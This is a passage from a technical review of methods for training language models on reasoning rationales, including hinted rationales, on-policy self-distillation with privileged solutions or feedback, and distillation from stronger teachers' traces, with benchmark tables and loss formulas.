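The two sets of experiments also use different baselines. STaR added a hinted rationale where there would otherwise have been none, whereas in Lee and colleagues' main test, the hinted rationale replaced a good answer-blind one. Hints therefore seem worth trying when a weak model has no other way to learn from a problem, but a poor choice when more sampling would produce an answer-blind solution. Neither group trained a weak model on hinted and answer-blind rationales for the same multiple-choice questions, which would be a cleaner test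 of the effect of task type.

### Removing the traces of the hint

A model that has seen the answer sometimes mentions it in its rationale. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, where they used a version of STaR to train a model to label security alerts as malicious or benign. When asked to explain the correct label, the model often wrote little more than that the answer was provided. The researchers rewrote the prompt to require evidence from specific fields of the alert, such as the command line and the parent process, and to forbid any reference to the known label. A larger model then scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for how much it read like independent analysis, and the researchers kept those scoring at least 3.

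Self-training with this filter raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 76.0%. The researchers didn't try self-training without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. Reinforcement learning alone, which needs no hinted rationales, reached 81.7%, and combining it with self-training reached 82.6%.

Others use simpler checks. *SkillFactory* (2025) drops any response that contains the word "hint", and its prompt gives the model a feigned doubt to write instead: "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again". In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, about 50 in 10,000 rationales worked backward from the label, and the researchers rewrote them by hand.

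Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, measured the effect of leaving references to the supplied answer in training rationales. An 8-billion-parameter model was given the correct diagnosis for 18,388 medical cases and wrote a rationale for each, often including a sentence such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". A smaller model trained on this text wrote similar sentences in 33.9% of test cases, although it was not given the diagnosis, and 89.1% of those sentences named the wrong disease. Deleting the sentences from the training data nearly eliminated them from the output and raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The gain is small, and a simple text search that copied the diagnosis of the most similar training case scored 39.4%.

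Removing the words doesn't necessarily remove the answer's influence. Peng and colleagues measured that influence by comparing how uncertain a model is about each next token with and without the answer $y$ in the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})-H(\cdot\mid x,y,r_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the rationale and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. A high value of the overall measure means that the answer influences the text even where none of the answer's words appear. When the researchers instructed the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the measure rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. They compare this effect to trying not to think of a white bear, though the measurements don't show that anything similar happens inside the model. The instruction also wasn't a strong test of concealment, since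 it reduced the overlap in wording with the answer only from 41.9 to 40.2.

Their fix has the model first write a skeleton, a list of steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate" with no results filled in, then write a rationale to fit it. This lowered the influence measure to 33.3. They also trained Qwen3-8B on rationales for 100,000 chatbot queries and tested it on the 2025 AIME problems. Its score fell from 70.0% before training to 33.3% with ordinary answer-conditioned rationales, 35.0% with the instruction to conceal the answer, and 44.2% with skeletons from a specially trained writer. Much of the drop may come from the training queries, which contained little competition mathematics, but the differences between the versions come from how the rationales were written. In a smaller experiment on open-ended chat questions, the skeleton method scored 48.2 and answer-blind rationales 45.2,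 so a visible answer can help if the model handles it well.

### Revealing the solution a piece at a time

Two other ways to limit the damage are to let a model see the answer but have it only score text, and to reveal less. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach in reinforcement learning. Its method, RGPO, needs a written reference solution for every training problem and cuts each solution into equal pieces. The model gets no hints on the first pass through the problems. After each pass, the hint for a problem grows by one piece if every attempt failed and shrinks by one if any succeeded. With four unaided attempts per problem, hints tend to shrink once the model's success rate passes about 16%.

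On later passes, the model attempts each problem both with and without its hint. It trains on the unaided attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains on a hinted attempt, with the hint removed as in STaR, only if that attempt earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt at the same problem.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and tested it without hints. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general knowledge. HINT is an earlier method that also gives hints during reinforcement learning.

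| Method | MATH-500 (%) | Mathematics average (%) | Other tests, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8 | 16.1 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 44.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| HINT | 48.6 | 21.8 | 29.9 |
| RGPO | 55.2 | 26.8 | 32.2 |

RGPO still trains on text that the model wrote with help it won't have later, so it could teach the habit that Lee and colleagues found. This is less likely because the hint is usually the start of a solution rather than its final answer, the model gets a hint only after failing, and it still earns rewards for answers it finds without help. But the starting model was also weak, and hints do the least harm to weak models. The researchers also didn't measure how early the model's answers appeared.

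A simulation with artificial problems shows why the restrictions matter. The researchers made the reference solutions wrong for three of the eight kinds of difficult step. On hard problems, GRPO without hints scored 0% and RGPO scored 99.5%, after accepting an average of only 7.4 hinted attempts per run. Training directly on the flawed references gave 12.8%, and RGPO did about as badly when it accepted hinted attempts without checking their reward. When the full reference was always visible during training, the model learned to copy the final answer from it. Accuracy then fell to 1%, the level of chance, when the reference was removed.

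## Learning from a copy of the model that sees the solution

During training, a model that sees the solution can score an attempt that the same model wrote without it, instead of writing a rationale. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In OPSD, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution, which is called privileged information because it is available in training but not in use. The method is on-policy because the student trains on text it writes itself, under the conditions it will face in use.

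*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, puts the number of works in this new field at more than two hundred. By then, several groups had found that the solution contributes much less than it first seemed to.

### Scoring an attempt word by word

One training step goes as follows:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
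2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It never writes that answer. The training program runs it over the student's attempt and records its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. The copy stays the same.

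Write $x$ for the problem, $s$ for the reference solution and $y$ for the student's attempt, which has $T$ tokens. The loss averages the gap between the two sets of probabilities over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\,p_{\text{copy}}(v\mid x,s,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{copy}}(v\mid x,s,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum, over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

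Suppose the student working on the baker's problem has written "6 trays of 12 rolls make", and that the vocabulary has only three words, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Next word | Student | Copy with the solution | Change in score | Student after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.65 |
| 62 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| hmm | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The divergence here is $0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.3}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.2}$, or about 0.37. A network gives each word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss falls fastest when each score moves in proportion to the copy's probability minus the student's, which gives the fourth column. After this change, the divergence is about 0.17. Real steps are much smaller because all positions share the same weights. The word "hmm" loses probability along with the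 wrong number because a model with the solution in its prompt rarely writes it.

Stylistic words, such as connectives, often produced larger gaps than mathematical ones, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much each vocabulary entry can add to the sum.

STaR's rationalization trains the model on text that it wrote with the answer in view, whereas OPSD's informed copy only supplies probabilities for text the student writes. If the student mistakenly writes "62", the copy's next probabilities depend on that mistake, so the student gets feedback on what to write after its own errors. The student also learns from attempts that the answer filter would discard. But the feedback still comes from a model that can see the solution, so the student could pick up a habit like the one Qwen3-8B learned from answer-conditioned rationales.

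### Error messages in place of solutions

At about the same time, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO needs no written solutions. The model attempts a programming problem several times, and a program runs each attempt. The informed copy then receives the feedback, such as a message that line 73 divided by zero. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the copy receives that too.

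In one example, the student wrote a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The copy disagreed with the student at the place where the code sets the end of the range, and at few others. This is much more specific than GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In SDPO, each possible token $v$ at each position gets its own advantage, where $f$ is the feedback:

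$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{p(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn from a problem when every attempt fails, because it still has the error messages.

Hübotter and colleagues compared kinds of feedback by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. Accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages and other program output, 42.6% with the model's own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Letting the copy change slowly along with the student worked slightly better than freezing it, but using the current student as the copy made training unstable.

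### The results in its favour

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table gives averages over the three competitions, with twelve attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO, best checkpoint (%) | OPSD, after 100 steps (%) | OPSD, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
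| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, then fell to 41.1% by step 100. The larger models gained much less, and at step 100 both were slightly behind GRPO's best scores.

OPSD needed only one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. More than half of GRPO's batches also eventually provided no signal, because every attempt at a problem earned the same reward. Robert and Qader cite an equal-budget comparison in which an OPSD step took longer than a GRPO step (20.6 seconds against 11.2), so OPSD's advantage is that it needs fewer steps. They also warn that each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points, and that choosing the best checkpoint inflates the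 scores.

The main test of SDPO was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The benefit grew with model size, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

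SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues see this brevity as a benefit, but it may contribute to what goes wrong on harder problems.

### Taking the solution away

Qwen3 models can write a long, exploratory chain of thought before answering (thinking on) or respond more directly (thinking off). In Zhao and colleagues' preferred set-up, the student wrote its training attempts with thinking off, while the copy scored them with thinking on. The copy therefore had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode, and either could have produced the gains.

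To separate them, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 mathematics problems, with the same final answer but different amounts of reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each version, and also with no reference solution. Before training, the model's accuracy on 384 new problems was about 80% with thinking on.

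| What the copy saw besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain after 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

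Training without a reference produced 58% to 84% of the gain from each of the six versions. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 every version of that model had fallen below its starting accuracy.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, varied the copy's thinking mode as well as the reference. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the two AIME tests and HMMT, using each version's best checkpoint:

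| Copy's thinking mode | Reference | Tested with thinking on (%) | Tested with thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | Correct solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | Another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | Correct solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |

With thinking on, all the trained versions scored within a point of each other, so their small gains can't show what caused them. The results with thinking off are clearer. Learning from a copy in thinking mode greatly improved the student's direct answers, and the improvement was largest when the copy didn't see the solution. The student had learned to produce thinking-mode reasoning even with thinking off. Its answers grew several times longer and often contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although the prompt's template had already closed the thinking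 block.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern on five competitions. After 100 training steps, students trained by a copy that did not see the solution scored higher than students trained by a copy that did, when both were tested with thinking off. The gaps were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three model sizes, although the smallest could be due to chance. They call this "reasoning arbitrage", since the student gains from an ability that the model already has with thinking on.

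### SDPO on unseen problems

SDPO's coding results have a different weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all the LiveCodeBench problems using half of each problem's test cases, then measured accuracy on the same problems using all the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

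| Model | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

Most of the gain carried over to new test cases, so the models had learned programs that solve the training problems. However, they had not become better at programming in general. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead on the training problems, but in the two Qwen models GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps, roughly twice the length of the original comparison.

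Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject (biology, chemistry, physics or materials science) also lowered its average accuracy in the remaining areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Training on tool use was an exception, where SDPO produced a small gain and GRPO a small loss.

Fitting the training problems closely is less of a drawback when those are the problems to be solved. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO on one very hard programming problem at a time, updating the model after each failed attempt. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

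### Lost doubts and lost variety

Loss of self-correction is the main suspected cause of the decline in mathematics performance. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models with thinking on for both the student and the informed copy. All five got worse on AIME and HMMT. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. When the researchers turned thinking off for Qwen3-4B's training attempts, its accuracy hardly changed.

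They then replaced the copy with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether the method itself or the solution caused the harm. The larger teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 39.2% when it didn't see the solution, but lowered it to 35.0% when it did. After training with the solution, the student also wrote "wait" less often, 2.54 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.85, whereas training without the solution barely changed the rate. In one attempt that went on to reach the correct answer, the teacher that saw the solution gave the student's word "but" about one 300,000th of the probability the student had given it.

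A model that has the solution seldom needs to reconsider, so training on its probabilities discourages words that the student needs. This would explain why the harm depends on how long the model may write. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, since they reached an answer sooner. At 32,000 tokens and above, where the originals could use the extra length to find their mistakes, most of that advantage disappeared or became a loss. Showing the copy only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

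Other experiments support this account. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that a similar method lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by 8 to 11 points per competition when the model's training attempts used thinking mode, and by little or nothing otherwise. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the fall in accuracy closely tracked the fall in words that express doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that this may lead models to state wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

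*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the effect of removing expressions of uncertainty more directly, without using a copy of the model that sees the solution. It had four models write 800 solutions each with those expressions suppressed, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for all four, in one case from 50% to 30%. The study compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, so training on so little text may account for part of the drop.

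There is also evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the informed copy discouraged words such as "wait" whether the student's attempts used thinking mode or not, yet only training on thinking-mode attempts lowered accuracy. When they left those words out of the loss, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. But they tested this only with thinking off, where training was already helping, so the result doesn't show what lowers accuracy in thinking mode. Kaur and colleagues leave the cause open, but suspect that the damage extends to any point where several continuations are plausible, and that "wait" and "but" are only the visible part of it.

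Robert and Qader describe the wider problem as collapse, a narrowing of the set of reasoning paths a model can produce. Adhinarta and colleagues saw this when Qwen3-14B made eight attempts at each training problem. It wrote fewer distinct programs after SDPO than after GRPO.

The loss formula may contribute. OPSD's formula penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the copy gives a high probability, which encourages the student to keep several options. SDPO's basic formula swaps the two distributions, which lets the student settle on one option. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 at step 50 with the swapped version, compared with 43.9% with the original. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and Agarwal used OPSD's version and still found that accuracy fell when all the text was in thinking mode.

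Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction in which each method first moves the weights with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's direction was weakly similar to it (+0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1), while OPSD's and SDPO's pointed slightly away from it (about −0.16). But this measure covers only the first small step and doesn't predict the result of a full training run, since OPSD's direction was just as poor in the runs that greatly improved the model's direct answers.

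### Changing what the copy sees

The informed copy may also rely on information the student doesn't have. For example, a copy that has read a solution containing an unusual substitution is likely to make that substitution itself. The student can learn to make it more often, but may not learn when to use it.

Qiu and Agarwal also found that the copy could reach the right answer without locating the student's mistake. They cut off 50 student attempts per model just after a mistake and had the copy finish them. The copy reached the right answer 75% to 89% of the time when it saw the solution, compared with 49% to 66% when it didn't. But when they asked the copy with the solution whether an attempt was correct so far, it recognized only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones. Its token probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to where the student went wrong.

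One response is to replace the solution with a description of its structure. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each solution as a starting state, a goal, a list of constraints and a sequence of steps. Each step names an operation, the conditions for using it and its result. Three Qwen3 models averaged 43.1%, 64.3% and 65.4% with this guidance, compared with 41.1%, 61.7% and 63.6% with full solutions. On held-out problems, the share of answers that cited a reference the student didn't have also fell, from 2.2% to 0.4%.

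The content of the guidance mattered, because guidance for a different problem lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 61.8%, the same as its starting value. But the averages combine the best checkpoint for each competition. When the researchers used one checkpoint per method for all three competitions, the structured version was 0.7 points behind at the smallest model size, level at the middle size and 0.7 points ahead at the largest.

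Much shorter hints can work about as well as the full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the full solution with three kinds of hint: the name of a strategy, a general way of framing the problem, and the problem's category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. The best of these hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 in the 8-billion-parameter one, but the full solution did slightly better in the smallest model. According to Kaur and colleagues, the coding company Cursor uses short hints of this kind to train its Composer 2.5 model.

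Another approach keeps the full solution and corrects the copy's probabilities. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the copy's internal activations so that it refers to the solution less and reconsiders more. The student then cites missing references and reconsiders its steps about as often as it did before training, and it is more accurate than with ordinary OPSD.

Another correction, Purified OPSD, reduces the part of the signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model's probabilities. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking on for both student and copy. After 100 steps, the three Qwen3 models were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, whereas ordinary OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. In this set-up, a copy without the solution would have given the same probabilities as the student and taught it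 nothing. The gain is therefore good evidence that seeing a solution can help, even though the solution wasn't the source of the largest gains in the earlier experiments. But the gain is small, and these experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of feedback, but their evidence comes from the coding test that reused its training problems.

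## Learning from rationales written by stronger models

In self-distillation, the teacher sees the solution but is otherwise no more capable than the student. A stronger teacher can write rationales for problems that the student may never solve alone. Usually, the teacher writes one or more rationales for each problem, and a filter removes those with wrong answers and sometimes those that are hard to read. Researchers then fine-tune the student, a smaller model, on the rest.

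Training on rationales written by a stronger model requires only the teacher's text. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, contrast this with distillation from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which requires access to those probabilities and assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens.

### Rationales as a separate task

An influential early version kept the rationale and the answer apart. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to write rationales for four datasets, using about ten worked examples for each. Their students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. A student sees each question twice. After the prefix "[label]" it learns to give the answer, and after "[rationale]" it learns to write PaLM's reasoning. Training minimizes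 the sum of two losses, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

In use, the student receives only the "[label]" prefix and answers immediately. These are the accuracies of the smallest student (ANLI is a harder relative of e-SNLI, and SVAMP is a set of arithmetic word problems):

| Training | e-SNLI (%) | ANLI (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
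|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale, then label, in one text | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |

Training on separate tasks worked best on all four datasets, but the gain was large only on ANLI. Writing the rationale first barely helped, which is consistent with Wadhwa and colleagues' results with small models on short questions. The much smaller teacher was nearly as useful as PaLM except on SVAMP.

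In the best-known result, a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI after training on labels and rationales for 80% of the dataset. PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt, so this partly reflects the difference between a model trained for the task and a general one. A more informative comparison is with a T5 of the same size trained on labels alone, which didn't match PaLM even with the whole dataset.

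### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

A student model has to write the steps before the answer on competition mathematics, and these rationales, which researchers usually call traces, run to thousands of tokens. In 2025, DeepSeek released six student models trained on traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training set had 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, and the rest were tasks such as writing and translation.

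For each reasoning problem, a partly trained version of R1 wrote several solutions, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. A program checked some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference answer. The researchers also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs. They did not train the student models with reinforcement learning.

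DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. The last row gives the resulting model's scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
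| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because it leaves out the training of the much larger teacher. But imitating a teacher that already exists is clearly the better use of a small budget. The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but far below GPT-4o's 49.9% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

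Yue and colleagues found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each had. But the models they tested that were trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts. They conclude that distillation introduces reasoning patterns the base model didn't have.

### Broken digits and shuffled steps

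It is less obvious what the student learns from a trace. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Two projects from the same period, s1 and LIMO, used about a thousand examples or fewer. Li, Cao and colleagues then damaged the training text in several ways to see which parts mattered.

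For this they used 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. To change the content of individual steps, the researchers replaced digits at random, deleted sentences containing words such as "wait", or used traces that ended in wrong answers. To change the order and connection of the steps, they used a language model to split each trace at each check or change of direction in the reasoning, then shuffled the pieces, deleted them or replaced them with pieces from other problems. They left the tidy solution after each trace intact. The averages below cover MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests.

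| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar words deleted | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

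The student kept most of its gain when trained on traces full of arithmetic errors, but none when the steps were shuffled. After training on shuffled steps, it still wrote long answers, but over 92% of them began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Li, Cao and colleagues infer that the student already has most of the mathematics it needs, and that it learns from the traces how to organize a long search in which each step responds to the one before. They got about the same accuracy when they trained fewer than 5% as many parameters, which suggests that the student doesn't have to absorb much new knowledge. Gandhi and colleagues found that wrong Countdown solutions prepared a model as well as correct ones, which is consistent with this inference.

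But content does matter, since accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. The collapse may have come so late because the correct digit remains the most common one until then. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random replacement sometimes matches it, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. The student can therefore still learn which digit is most likely to be right. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the student can't learn this. If this explanation is right, the student tolerated errors partly because they were random and cancelled out, and a teacher's consistent mistakes might do more harm.

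The smaller differences in the table are also within the range of chance. Deleting a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" gave 62.3%, slightly worse than deleting all of them. These tests used only one student, which was already good at mathematics. When the researchers trained other models on the 17,000 R1 traces, Llama-3.1-8B gained very little on hard problems. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in one olympiad collection, even with eight attempts at each. Across students, one attempt after fine-tuning did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Learning the structure of an argument therefore seems to help mainly when the student can already supply the steps. The R1 students trained on nearly fifty times as many examples, which may have taught them more of the content as well.

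### When a stronger teacher is worse

Small students can even do worse with more sophisticated traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short, direct solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Separately, they compared solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with those from a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family. These are the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

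| Student's parameters | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) | Large teacher (%) | Small teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The three smallest students did worse when trained on long traces than on short solutions, while the three largest did better. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less, and only the smallest student did clearly better with the small teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when trained on a mixture of one long trace to every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone.

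This limit is not fixed. The smallest R1 student has only 1.5 billion parameters, yet it learned from long traces well enough to score 28.9% on AIME. It had far more training text and started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues found that mathematics-specialized versions lose less from long traces, and they suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is part of the problem.

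A more capable teacher doesn't always produce better training traces. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's traces. Qwen-2.5-3B reached 34.2% with traces from Qwen-3-8B, but only 29.6% with those from DeepSeek-R1 and 22.9% with those from GPT-OSS-120B, although both teachers scored higher than Qwen-3-8B on the tests. Across students, the teacher's own score had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the student's result, and the teacher's size had almost no correlation with it.

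Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, explain how a difference in style between teacher and student can hurt the student's performance. In training, the student predicts each step from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from steps it wrote itself. If its style differs slightly from the teacher's at each step, the differences add up over a long trace, and the student ends up continuing text unlike anything it trained on.

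### Choosing or rewriting traces for a particular student

One remedy is to choose traces that the student finds probable, but these may only repeat what it already does. Yang and colleagues look for text that is surprising to the student and still among the continuations it considers likely. For each token $t_k$ in a trace, they take its rank in the student's list of possible next tokens and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Their score, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

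$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)},$$

and lower is better. A first-choice token with probability 0.6 has a ratio of 1.96. A second choice with probability 0.1 has a ratio of 0.87, so it counts as better teaching material. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 60 scores 8.7, because it is too foreign to the student.

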